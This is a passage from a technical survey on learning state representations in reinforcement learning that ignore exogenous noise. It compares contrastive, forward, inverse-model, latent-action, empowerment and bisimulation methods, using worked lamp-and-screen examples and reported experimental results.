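Misra and colleagues tested the methods in three environments. In GridWorld, an agent on a $12 \times 12$ grid sees only the area around it and has 12 steps to reach a key. The other two are first-person shooting games from the ViZDoom collection, one with a single monster and one with many. To add exogenous noise, they drew ten colored diamonds over each image. The diamonds start at random in every episode and then follow fixed paths. After training each encoder on videos, they froze it and trained an agent on its output. They ran each experiment three times.

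Without noise, agents did well with both forward modeling and contrastive learning. The autoencoder worked in ViZDoom but not in GridWorld. When the diamonds appeared at new random positions in every frame, forward modeling performed almost as well, even with more diamonds. Misra and colleagues expected contrastive learning to filter out slight pixel noise in ViZDoom better than forward modeling, and it did.

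Adding moving diamonds to the scene reversed that order. Agents with contrastive encoders failed completely. Forward modeling still produced useful encoders, but its performance in GridWorld was much lower and fell further as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. Misra and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the scene from each encoder's output. The reconstructions from the contrastive encoders showed the diamonds but missed important parts of the scene.

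The comparison method, ACRO, also uses the actions, learning to infer them from pairs of frames. It performed best in every environment, and its performance fell less than forward modeling's as the noise grew. These results fit the theory, but they could reflect either a fundamental limit or ordinary difficulties in training.

Contrastive learning fails worst because any feature that links two frames is enough to solve its task. Ten diamonds on fixed paths identify a real pair of frames almost perfectly, as the walls did in Sokoban, so the agent's position adds almost no useful information.

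A small example from Misra and colleagues makes the comparison exact. The agent's state and the noise are one bit each, and both flip at every step of the video. Each image shows the two bits and $m$ blurred pixels, which are correct with probability 0.8. Of these, $l$ copy the noise and $m - l$ copy the state. A contrastive encoder that keeps the noise has exactly the same loss as one that keeps the state, whatever $l$ is. For forward modeling, the losses are

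$$1 + 0.278\,l \;\text{ bits if it keeps the state}, \qquad 1 + 0.278\,(m-l) \;\text{ bits if it keeps the noise},$$

so it prefers the state as long as the noise fills less than half of the blurred pixels.

Forward modeling has this advantage in the example only because the model predicts each pixel separately. A model of the whole image would account for the fact that all copies of an unknown bit agree apart from the blur. It would lose exactly 1 bit in either case, so its loss would favor neither. The experiments used a squared error, which also adds up errors pixel by pixel, and larger diamonds did more damage.

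### Comparing two people's videos

The lower bound assumes that all the videos come from one source. In *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, Alexander Levine, Peter Stone and Amy Zhang show that two sources can be enough if the people in them behave differently. Suppose Ann flips the lamp with probability 0.1 at each step and Bob with probability 0.6. The screen switches with probability 0.1 in both sets of videos. Only the lamp changes at different rates in the two sets, so only the lamp can be under their control.

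In the simplest case, the lamp starts on, and a classifier sees one frame from the next step and guesses whose video it is. By then the lamp is off in 10% of Ann's videos and 60% of Bob's. The best guess is "Bob" if the lamp is off and "Ann" if it is on, and the screen doesn't improve the guess. The trained classifier therefore encodes whether the lamp is on, without having been trained on labels for the lamp.

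In longer videos this stops working, because eventually the lamp is on about half the time for both people. Levine, Stone and Zhang therefore compare pairs of successive frames. For each time step, their algorithm CRAFT trains a model to estimate the log-odds that a pair came from Ann. If the lamp was on in the first frame and equally many such pairs came from each person, the log-odds are $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$ when it stays on and $\ln(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$ when it goes off. The estimates cluster around these two values regardless of what is on the screen, and each cluster corresponds to one state of the lamp in the second frame.

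CRAFT works forward from the start, where the controllable state is known. It uses clusters at the first step to sort the videos by their state at the second, then clusters within each group to sort them again, and so on. It merges two groups if it can't tell their frames apart. A simpler version that trains a new classifier on every group might multiply its errors at each step. CRAFT trains all its models on the original videos, and the number of misclassified videos grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

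The guarantee requires the controllable state to change deterministically and start the same way in every episode, and both people to ignore the noise. Every possible transition must occur often enough, with a reasonable share from each person. At every state, the relative odds of any two next states must differ between the two people by a factor of at least $e^\alpha$. For Ann and Bob, the odds of "off" against "on" differ by a factor of 13.5, so $\alpha = 2.6$. The bound on the number of examples grows as $1/\alpha^4$, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by 16. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the amount of exogenous noise, so it avoids the exponential growth.

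So far, the only evidence beyond the proof is one artificial test. Each frame had 128 bits, whose order changed from step to step. One bit was the controllable state, and the other 127 mixed that state with uncontrollable bits. The table shows how accurately each method decoded the state, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | 500 videos per person | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
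| Guessing the person from one frame | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Guessing the person from two frames | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

The two-frame method gets worse with more data because the test includes decoy bits. Two successive decoys together carry about as much information about the person as two successive states do, but none about the state.

CRAFT finds what people control, which is right for task A, but in task B the agent also needs the screen. If Ann and Bob were trying to match the lamp to the screen, they would look at the screen before acting, which would break the condition that they ignore noise. Levine, Stone and Zhang point out that an encoder might then pick up the uncontrollable feature, which could be an advantage because experts react to things that affect their rewards.

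### Guessing the missing actions

Another approach is to infer the missing actions rather than the state. A latent action model does this with two networks. The first turns two successive frames into a short code, and the second predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole frame, so it should contain only what the earlier frame doesn't reveal, which is hopefully the action. LAPO, the standard method, labels a large video collection with these codes, trains a policy to predict them, and then learns which code stands for which action from a few examples labeled with the true actions (Lachapelle, 2025, *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*).

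Misra and colleagues note that their lower bound applies here too, since a code can describe the noise if that explains more of the change between frames. But a different kind of noise causes the problem here, namely noise that the current frame doesn't fully predict. Given the current frame, a lamp that someone flips half the time leaves 1 bit to explain. The screen leaves 0.469 bits and the coin 1 bit, while a diamond on a fixed path leaves nothing if the frame shows where it is heading. The coin, which a state encoder can drop, therefore explains as much of the change as the action does. If the person flips the lamp only one time in twenty, the action explains only 0.286 bits, less than the screen.

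Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, work this out for linear networks and prove that training amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whether or not the agent causes them. In simulations, noise spread evenly over all directions did little harm even at half the strength of the agent's effects. When other agents caused the noise, the model learned the agent's actions first if the others' effects were half as strong as the agent's, but learned the others' actions first if their effects were twice as strong.

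They also found that the code contains less information about the action when the people in the videos behave more predictably, because the second network can then infer the action from the current frame. Random behavior helps a latent action model, but it can eliminate the margin that a state encoder needs.

Lachapelle proves that a version of LAPO with discrete codes gives every action its own code, with the same meaning in every frame. The proof requires that different actions always have different effects. The frames in which people take a given action must also form one connected region, and the regions for any two actions must overlap. Without these two conditions, a code could mean "flip" in some frames and "leave" in others, as it would in the lamp example if it encoded whether the lamp ends up on. The most important requirement is that the next frame is a deterministic function of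 the current frame and the action. Given the current frame, only the action can then affect the next one, so this assumption rules out the coin and the screen.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) return to exogenous noise in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. They prove that for linear models, if the noise varies in every direction of the observation, every optimal solution has a code that depends on the next frame's noise. They also tested an existing nonlinear model on robot videos, using copies in which a different robot makes the same movement. The model computed its code from an original first frame and a second frame showing the other robot. When it predicted the next frame from the original first frame and this code, the result looked like the other robot, which shows that the code contained the robot's appearance as well as its movement.

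In a small grid world where one row of pixels changed independently at every step, the ordinary model also encoded more of this noise as the noise got stronger, which shows the same effect as the coin example in a nonlinear network.

More realistic tests gave similar results. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested LAPO on simulated robots with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colors. LAPO did worse than simply imitating the few labeled examples. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that, in a similar test, moving backgrounds cut LAPO's performance by a factor of 2.7, and all three distractions together cut it by a factor of 4.4.

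Nikulin and colleagues improved the codes eightfold, measured by how well a linear model could predict the true actions from them. One change was to enlarge the code from 128 to 8,192 dimensions. Training can't separate actions from noise, so it can only aim to keep everything, which is the same solution as remembering every maze. The resulting agents improved at most twofold and were only slightly better than imitation.

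Other remedies add information that plain video lacks. Lee and colleagues show that training on the same movement against two different backgrounds helps, as does making the code predict something the background doesn't affect, such as the action. *Segment to Focus* (2026) avoids action labels by using image segmentation to direct the model's attention, which helps only if the segmentation picks out the right object. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) does not claim to recover the true causes of change, and leaves later supervision to give the codes their meaning.

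Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses the comparison between people to identify the actions themselves. A television that changes channel equally often for every viewer may be faulty, but if the rate depends on the viewer, someone must be using a remote control. Schur proves that the actions and their effects, though not the actions' names, can be recovered from videos labelled with the person in each, provided that the number of actions is known and the people's habits vary enough.

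That last condition is demanding because, with two actions, it requires that in every situation one person always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Ann and Bob don't meet it. Their videos could come from a reliable switch that they use 10% and 60% of the time, or equally well from two unreliable actions that change the lamp with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6. Schur's method would return the second explanation, because it selects the least extreme effects that fit the data. CRAFT can still find the lamp from the same videos, since it assumes that the switch is reliable and doesn't identify the actions.

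A few action labels are often easier to obtain than such a varied group of people. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labels for 1% of the data were enough for the code to follow the agent instead of the stronger noise. Nikulin and colleagues used labels for 2.5% of their data while training the codes, instead of saving them for the final step. The agents' performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to almost half the score of an agent trained with every label. Even then, the representation kept more than the controllable state.

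## Keeping only what the agent can control

An agent that records all its actions can learn which parts of the scene respond to them without predicting future frames. A multi-step inverse model works backwards. It receives the encoder's outputs for two observations, $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$, and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Training minimizes

$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k\big),$$

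averaged over the data and over different numbers of steps $k$. An encoder that merges nothing also reaches the minimum, so the aim is to find the encoder with the fewest outputs among those that reach it.

### Why the screen drops out

Suppose each observation shows a controllable state $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$, and the agent ignored $\xi$ when it collected the data. The probability of a later observation $x'$ is then a product of three factors:

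$$P(x' \mid x, a, k) = q(x' \mid s', \xi')\; P(s' \mid s, a, k)\; P(\xi' \mid \xi, k).$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first action was $a$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)$ times this product. The first and last factors are the same for every action, so they cancel:

$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, k)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b, k)}.$$

The best prediction depends only on $s$ and $s'$, so keeping $\xi$ does not improve it. If the lamp is on now and off at the next step, the agent must have flipped it, whatever the screen and the coin show. The smallest encoder therefore keeps only the lamp's state. Its partition is the coarsest bisimulation for task A, although training used no rewards.

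The argument fails if the agent's actions depended on the noise. Suppose the agent flips the lamp with probability 0.9 when the lamp and screen differ, and with probability 0.1 when they match. Over two steps, the screen's first value then helps predict the first action, so the encoder has to keep the screen as well as the lamp.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tested this in a simulated maze with one added noise variable. The agent's movements combined a push toward a goal with a push that depended on the noise. When the goal accounted for 95% of the movement, the encoder largely ignored the noise. It encoded more of the noise at 60%, and more still at 20%. An agent that acts at random always meets the condition, but it may take a very long time to reach some states.

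### Why one step is not enough

A one-step inverse model can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. Consider a corridor with positions 1 to 6, where an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. An encoder could label the positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Each move to the right then advances the label by one step in the cycle, and each move to the left takes it back one step. At the ends, the label stays at 1 if the agent went left and at 3 if it went right. The inverse model can therefore predict every action perfectly from these labels, even though the encoder merges position 1 with position 4.

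Looking two steps ahead separates them. An agent that starts at position 2 and is at position 1 two steps later must have gone left first. If it is at position 4, it must have gone right first.

### Learning from repeated attempts

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* uses the example of an agent walking past a duck pond to show how several earlier methods fail. HOMER, a contrastive method, learns to tell real transitions from fake ones. The ducks' positions help it do this, so it can create a separate abstract state for each arrangement of ducks. One-step inverse models ignore the ducks but can merge different positions on the path. Bisimulation also ignores the ducks, but until the agent finds a reward, all states look bisimilar because every reward seems to be zero, so the abstraction doesn't help the agent explore.

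The same work introduced an algorithm called PPE, for Predictive Path Elimination. Each episode must start in nearly the same controllable state, and that state must change almost deterministically. At each time step, PPE does the following:

1. It extends every saved action sequence by each possible action.
2. It runs the extended sequences many times in random order, and trains a classifier to guess from the last observation which sequence the agent followed.
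3. If two sequences get nearly the same probability for every observation, they lead to the same state, so PPE discards one of them.

Suppose the lamp starts on. After two steps there are four possible action sequences. If the lamp ends on, "leave, leave" and "flip, flip" are equally likely, so PPE keeps only one of them. It also keeps one of the two sequences that end with the lamp off. PPE therefore keeps two sequences at every step, whereas without elimination the number would double each time.

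With $S$ controllable states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, the number of episodes PPE needs is of order

$$S^2A^2H \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,SAH}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate classifiers and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The size of the exogenous part doesn't appear. For the lamp, with a logarithmic term of 20, PPE's own formula calls for at most 5,120 episodes per time step. The guarantee for plain video asked for trillions of videos with a logarithmic term of the same size, though for a different kind of accuracy.

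One test was a combination lock with ten actions per step, where only the right sequence of actions earns the full reward. The background consisted of bits that flip with probability 0.1, like the screen. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Of the five other methods, only a standard algorithm with an exploration bonus solved any, and it failed beyond 10 steps. The methods that solved none included a one-step inverse model, a learned bisimulation metric and HOMER. In a grid world with moving ellipses drawn over the image, PPE made about 200,000 comparisons between action sequences. With enough data, it never merged sequences that led to different states, but in 56 cases it failed to merge sequences that led to the same state.

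### One long run without resets

A robot usually can't return to the same starting state after every attempt. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) presents AC-State, a method that doesn't require these resets. It trains the inverse model on one continuous run and limits how much information the encoder's output can hold. Lamb, Islam and colleagues also argue that no partition coarser than the true controllable state reaches the minimum loss. The argument assumes that the controllable state is finite and changes deterministically, that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps, and that the data cover every state and action.

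AC-State was tested on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys around it and people walking past. From six hours of data (14,000 samples), the encoder recovered the nine positions. When another network tried to reconstruct the scene from the encoder's output, the arm appeared in the right place and the television screen was blank. A one-step inverse model merged the center-left, center and center-right positions, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder merged positions in which the arm looked similar.

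AC-State also handles the wall of mazes, which is difficult without action labels. Given nine mazes and one agent's actions, it recovered that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. In a harder version, where a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, an agent acting at random reached no more than a quarter of the maze in 25,000 steps. An agent that used the states it had learned so far to plan routes to rarely visited places covered the whole maze in the same number of steps.

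### Two loops from home

The proof has a gap. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that $D$ steps can be too few for the inverse model. One of its examples has four states, which we can picture as a home, a garden, a porch and a shed. One loop goes from home through the garden, then the porch, and back. The other goes from home through the shed and back. The agent has a choice only at home. The longest trip between two places, from the shed to the porch, takes three steps, so $D = 3$.

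| Steps after leaving home | Where the agent can be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Garden or shed |
| 2 | Porch or home |
| 3 | Home, garden or shed |
| 4 | Anywhere |

The porch and the shed never appear in the same row until the fourth step, so a model that looks at most three steps ahead and is given the number of steps taken never has to distinguish them. But merging them would ruin a task that rewards the agent only on the porch. Looking four steps ahead solves the problem, because an agent on the porch at that point must have taken the short loop first, and an agent in the shed must have taken the long loop first.

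Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the number of steps needed to separate them in this way. They prove that any finite witness distance is at most $2D^2 + D$, and they construct environments where AC-State fails with fewer than about $D^2/2$ steps.

The witness distance can also be infinite. Suppose both loops have two places and take three steps. If the agent is at either place on the left loop, we can infer only that it went left, and once it is home, that choice has no further effect. AC-State therefore merges the two places on the left loop, however long its horizon is. The merged state sometimes leads home and sometimes to itself, so the agent can't plan with it. This happens only in periodic environments, where the number of steps between visits to a state is always a multiple of some number greater than 1.

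Their fix, ACDF, adds a second loss that trains the encoder so that its current output and the action predict its next output. This is the self-prediction condition of Ni and colleagues. The added loss separates the two places because one always leads home and the other never does. If the reward depends only on the controllable state, the resulting encoder is also a model-irrelevance abstraction. In a periodic environment with image observations, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. On the nine ordinary mazes, both succeeded every time.

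Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases. If at least one controllable state can lead directly to itself, $D$ steps are enough. AC-State works in the lamp example because leaving the lamp alone keeps it in the same state.

### Waiting for the noise to pass

AC-State and ACDF have no bound on how much data they need. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives the first such bound for an agent that can't reset. Its algorithm, STEEL, uses the fact that in a deterministic system, repeating any sequence of actions eventually leads to a cycle of states. Repeatedly flipping a switch, for example, alternates it between on and off. The agent can therefore return to the same controllable state as often as needed without knowing which state it is.

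To find the length of a cycle, STEEL tries each possible length, starting with the longest. For each one, it trains a classifier to separate the frames at one position in the supposed cycle from the frames at the other positions. If the length is too long, the same state appears in both groups and the classifier fails. STEEL then uses similar comparisons to check whether a state on the cycle is already known. For its next sequence of actions, it chooses one that is guaranteed to take the agent out of the known part of the map from any state in it.

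If the frames were close together in time, the classifier could use the screen to tell them apart. STEEL therefore collects frames that are at least one mixing time apart. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the noise's starting value changes the probability of any event by at most 0.25, which is four steps for the screen. The total number of steps grows at most linearly with the mixing time and polynomially with the number of controllable states, and doesn't depend on how many values the noise can take.

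STEEL found the exact encoder in all 20 runs of every experiment. One experiment, a 40-state lock hidden among 512 bits, took about 8 million steps. The nine mazes took 41 million steps, compared with thousands for AC-State and ACDF. STEEL needs some of those extra steps to guarantee its result in the worst case. AC-State and ACDF also used networks designed to focus on one maze at a time.

STEEL's main weakness is that even a rare departure from determinism can break it. PPE tolerates occasional failures because each new episode clears their effects, but STEEL runs without resets. A lamp switch that fails one time in a hundred would violate STEEL's assumptions.

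### Skills instead of single actions

AC-State and ACDF need data from an agent that ignored the noise. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* gives the agent a goal that leads it to behave this way. The agent learns a set of policies, called skills, and tries to make them as easy as possible to tell apart by their results. The empowerment of a state $s_0$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0),$$

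where $Z$ is the skill and $S^+$ is a later state, either a fixed number of steps ahead or at a random time. In the lamp example this is 1 bit. The agent can make sure that the lamp is on or that it is off, but it has no influence on the screen or the coin.

Training requires a model that guesses the skill from the first and last states. We can write this model as

$$q\big(z \mid \phi(s_0),\, \psi(s^+)\big),$$

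where $\phi$ is the forward representation and $\psi$ is the backward representation. Both are minimal if they merge two states whenever exchanging one for the other never changes the best guess.

The two representations group states differently. If a door is locked or unlocked with equal probability when the agent arrives, the backward representation merges the two situations because the agent reaches both in the same way. The forward representation separates them because the agent can do more if the door is unlocked. In the lamp example, the backward representation keeps only the lamp, since the lamp's final state reveals the skill. The forward representation merges all eight states because the skill "have the lamp on" is available from every state, either by leaving the lamp or by flipping it. The forward representation thus allows actions to have different names in different states, as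 an MDP homomorphism does.

Many current methods use the same representation for both purposes. In a small example, forcing two states with the same forward representation to also share the same backward representation reduced empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0.

### What empowerment ignores

The main theorem is that an agent can maximize empowerment with a set of skills that ignores every feature that the agent can't affect and that doesn't affect what it can control. Such a feature carries no information about the skill, so only the rest of the final state helps identify it. If a policy reacts to the feature, a policy that ignores it can produce equally distinguishable results by choosing actions at random with suitable probabilities.

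Optimal skills can still depend on these features. For example, an agent with two identical "flip" buttons could choose between them based on what the screen shows, without changing any outcome. The paper therefore assumes that the agent uses as little information as possible to produce the same results. It also assumes that the noise can get from any value to any other. Under these assumptions, both minimal representations ignore the noise.

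The two representations together can still leave out something that matters. In the counterexample, the agent reaches states H and K with equal probability under every action, so they have the same backward representation. From both states, one action leads to J and another to L, but a third leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. The third action doesn't contribute to empowerment because its outcomes are a mixture of the other two actions' outcomes, so the forward representation also merges H and K.

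The loss is small if the reward depends only on the state. A blend of J and L is never better than the better of the two, so H and K have the same best action and differ only in the value of an action an optimal agent doesn't need. Bisimulation would separate H and K for any reward that gives J and L different values.

Under stronger conditions, the backward representation for $n$-step empowerment is complete, meaning it separates all values of the relevant part of the state. This part must change deterministically, and for any two of its values there must be some state from which the agent can reach both in exactly $n$ steps. Each skill then leads from a given start to a single final state, so different final states imply different skills. The reachability condition is close to requiring a finite witness distance, and it also fails in periodic environments.

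Under these conditions, the backward representation is the most general bisimulation that keeps every relevant feature. It is sufficient for any reward that depends only on those features, but it may not be minimal. In the lamp example, $n = 1$ is enough, and the partition is the same as the one for task A. If the agent also controlled a second lamp that brought no reward, the backward representation would keep both lamps, while the coarsest bisimulation for task A would keep only the first.

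### Maze, Ant and Kitchen

The experiments used METRA, an existing method for learning skills, which trains one representation instead of a separate pair. There were three environments, each with added noise that was correlated over time:

| Environment | Original observation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
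| Kitchen | 64 × 64 color image | 10 × 10 color patch |

In all three, changing the original part of the observation altered the representation roughly a thousand times more, measured by variance, than changing the noise did. Agents that learned tasks from the frozen representation earned higher returns than agents that learned from the noisy observations. In the maze, a linear readout recovered the agent's coordinates almost perfectly. The representation remained insensitive to the noise when the noise was independent in training but correlated in testing, and when the networks were much larger.

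A neural-network method based on the bisimulation metric did worse in the maze. It largely ignored independent noise but encoded much more of it when the noise was correlated over time. The learned transition model could then predict the next noise value from the current one, so states that differed only in noise seemed to have different futures. The exact metric puts such states at distance zero, as it does for the screen in task A, so the problem comes from the training rather than the definition. The bisimulation encoder also became much less sensitive to one of the agent's coordinates when the reward depended only on the other, as the definition requires.

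### What the missing screen costs

In task B, ignoring the screen lowers the average return. If the screen is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, an agent that sees only the lamp averages 1, while an agent that sees whether the lamp and screen match averages 1.4. Both have a 0.5 chance of a match at the first step, before they have acted. After that, the chance stays at 0.5 for the first agent but rises to 0.9 for the second.

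An agent that sees only the lamp could recover part of the difference by remembering its last action and reward, though it would no longer be acting on the encoder's output alone. If each reward arrives just after the next action, the agent always knows whether the lamp and screen matched one step ago. From the third reward on, it can produce a match with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, for a return of 1.16.

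Lamb and colleagues therefore claim that the controllable state is sufficient only if the reward doesn't depend on the noise. PPE's saved action sequences are still good for exploring whatever the reward is, because they bring the lamp into every state it can reach. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* combines these sequences with PSDP, an algorithm that learns a policy from the full observations and the rewards. The amount of data needed still depends on the number of controllable states, not the number of exogenous ones. In task B, the agent would explore with the lamp and then learn to use the screen.

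Requiring the encoder to predict the reward as well as the actions also makes it keep the screen, but this produces four abstract states, twice as many as task B needs.

### Lights and barriers

Some features are beyond the agent's control but affect what its actions do. Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle that blocks a robot arm, for example, as part of the state to keep. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* also calls an uncontrollable feature relevant to control if it affects how the controllable part changes. The screen in task B isn't relevant under this definition because it doesn't affect the lamp, even though the reward depends on the screen.

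A traffic light can be either kind of feature. If a red light lowers a barrier, it affects the car's movement, so the color helps an inverse model infer the car's action. A car that hasn't moved at a green light must have chosen to stop, but one that hasn't moved at a red light might have tried to go. If the light only determines whether the driver gets a fine, the inverse model can drop it, as in Rakelly's example.

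The faulty lamp switch works like the barrier. Suppose the agent tries to flip the lamp half the time, and the attempt fails with probability 0.01 when the coin shows heads and never when it shows tails. If the lamp hasn't changed, the probability that the agent tried to flip it is about 1% on heads and zero on tails. The smallest encoder that predicts the action as well as possible therefore keeps the coin and has four states. Exact bisimulation finds the same four states in task A, so the inverse model is just as sensitive to tiny differences.

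None of the completeness guarantees covers a traffic light that changes at random. If the light affects the car, it is part of the relevant state, which AC-State, ACDF, STEEL and the empowerment result all require to change deterministically. PPE allows only rare exceptions to this. A light on a fixed schedule is deterministic, but it violates the connectivity condition in the empowerment result. The starting point determines the light's color $n$ steps later, so the agent can never reach both a red and a green light from there in the same number of steps. The proof that the backward representation keeps every relevant feature therefore applies only when the agent can influence all of them.

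## Training networks to ignore distractions

Inverse models and empowerment discard the screen even in task B, whereas the coarsest bisimulation keeps exactly what matters for reward. But this bisimulation is an ideal partition of a known MDP. An agent that learns from images has to approximate it with a neural network while still learning what brings reward.

### Turning bisimulation into a loss

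Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train an encoder $\phi$ together with a model that has two parts. One part predicts the reward $r$ from the encoder's output and the action. The other predicts the encoder's output for the next observation $x'$. With $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ for the two learned parts, the losses are

$$\big(\hat R(\phi(x),a) - r\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log \hat P\big(\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big).$$

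These correspond to the reward-prediction and self-prediction conditions, which together define a model-irrelevance abstraction. Adding them to an ordinary learning method greatly improved its scores on Atari games.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, add a third loss, based on the bisimulation metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats five steps:

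1. The encoder turns the latest images into a vector $z$. The policy picks an action from $z$, and the agent stores the resulting transition.
2. The agent draws a batch of stored transitions and pairs each one with another at random.
3. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), updates the policy and its value estimates. The value estimates also adjust the encoder.
4. The encoder changes so that the distance between the two vectors in each pair moves closer to a target. The target is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next vectors.
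5. The dynamics model learns to predict the next vector from the current vector and the action.

Suppose the two transitions in a pair have vectors $u$ and $v$ and rewards $r_u$ and $r_v$, and the dynamics model predicts the distributions $G_u$ and $G_v$ for their next vectors. The loss in the fourth step is

$$\Big( |r_u - r_v| + \gamma\, W_2(G_u, G_v) - \|u - v\|_1 \Big)^2,$$

where training treats $G_u$ and $G_v$ as fixed. $W_2$ is a variant of the transport distance. The dynamics model outputs Gaussian distributions, for which $W_2$ has a simple formula, so the agent has no transport problem to solve.

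In task A, the fixed-policy distance between a lit lamp and an unlit one is 1 under the optimal policy. An encoder that outputs 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one reproduces this distance, so its loss is zero.

DBC departs from the exact metric by comparing states under the current policy, measuring distance differently on the two sides of the equation, and using learned dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only for a policy that improves continuously. In practice, the policy takes the encoder's output as its input, so a bad encoder can stop it from improving.

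### Videos behind a robot

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that the agent sees only through a camera. They used a plain background and two with exogenous noise, one showing colored circles that drift like gas particles and the other showing natural videos. On the plain background, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. With the circles, DBC's returns held steady while those of other methods began to fall, and with natural videos DBC did substantially better than the rest. An agent trained with circles also coped with videos it had never seen.

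The encoder was also useful for related tasks. The researchers trained it on a walking robot, froze it, and then used its output to train new policies to stand and to run. They note that the same encoder would probably not help the robot pick up objects, because a reward for walking does not train it to represent them.

Another test used a simulated highway with clouds, shadows and 20 other vehicles. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove an average of 179 meters per episode, compared with 123 for SAC without a representation loss and 107 for DeepMDP. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less violent.

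### Collapse and explosion

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found two ways this kind of training can fail. The first is collapse. Under the current policy, no two states can be further apart than the largest difference in expected reward divided by $1-\gamma$. If the agent hasn't yet found any reward, that limit is zero, so an encoder that maps every image to the same vector has a perfect loss. The policy then can't tell states apart, which makes the reward even harder to find. The original metric doesn't have this problem in principle, because it considers every action, not only those the policy takes.

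The second failure is explosion, where the distances between encoded states keep growing. Suppose two states have equal rewards, the discount factor is 0.99, and the dynamics model always predicts next vectors 2% further apart than the current ones. The target is then $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$ times the current distance. If the encoder matches the target each time, the distance grows tenfold in about 236 rounds. The true metric can't grow like this, but the learned distance can because the model can predict vectors that no real state produces.

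To prevent explosion, the method keeps all vectors, including predicted ones, inside a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the true metric allows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the diameter is 100. To prevent collapse, the method gives the agent an extra reward when its dynamics model predicts badly, which encourages exploration. It also trains the encoder so that the action taken between two successive observations can be predicted from their encodings.

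In one test, an agent balancing a pole earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled even without noise. SAC solved the noiseless version but failed when independent random numbers made up a large part of the observation. The agent solved both versions when it used the ball and the exploration reward together. In a second task, where a car must rock its way up a hill, every method without the exploration reward earned almost no reward, and DBC with the exploration reward but without the ball was unstable. The combined method also did much better than DBC on two robot tasks with natural videos, so it helped with both independent and exogenous noise.

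### Transitions missing from the data

An agent that learns offline has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* why this is a problem for a loss that compares the distance between two states with the distance between the states that follow them.

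Suppose $s$ and $t$ are equivalent, and the data contain a zero-reward transition from $s$ to $s'$ and another from $t$ to $t'$, but no transitions from $s'$ or $t'$. If an encoder puts $s$ and $t$ at distance 1 and $s'$ and $t'$ at distance $1/\gamma$, the equation balances and the loss is zero, even though the true distance between $s$ and $t$ is zero. With complete data, the transitions from $s'$ and $t'$ would expose the error.

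Penalizing distances that are too small more heavily than distances that are too large makes the learned distance depend less on state pairs outside the data. This is because, as the imbalance grows, the learned distance approaches the largest one that the recorded actions support.

They also found a mismatch of scale in SimSR, a method that measures distance by the angle between two vectors. This distance can't exceed 2, but with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target can reach 100, which no encoder can match. Multiplying the reward difference by $1-\gamma$ lowers the largest target to 1. Without this scaling, SimSR failed on almost all of 12 robot datasets. On eight image datasets, the two changes together raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to 4,043, while the best of four methods without a metric scored 3,571.

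### Enough information, but too much of it

Even with complete data and frequent rewards, an encoder that merges nothing also satisfies DeepMDP's two losses. In task A, the losses make the encoder keep the lamp, but something else has to make it drop the screen and the coin.

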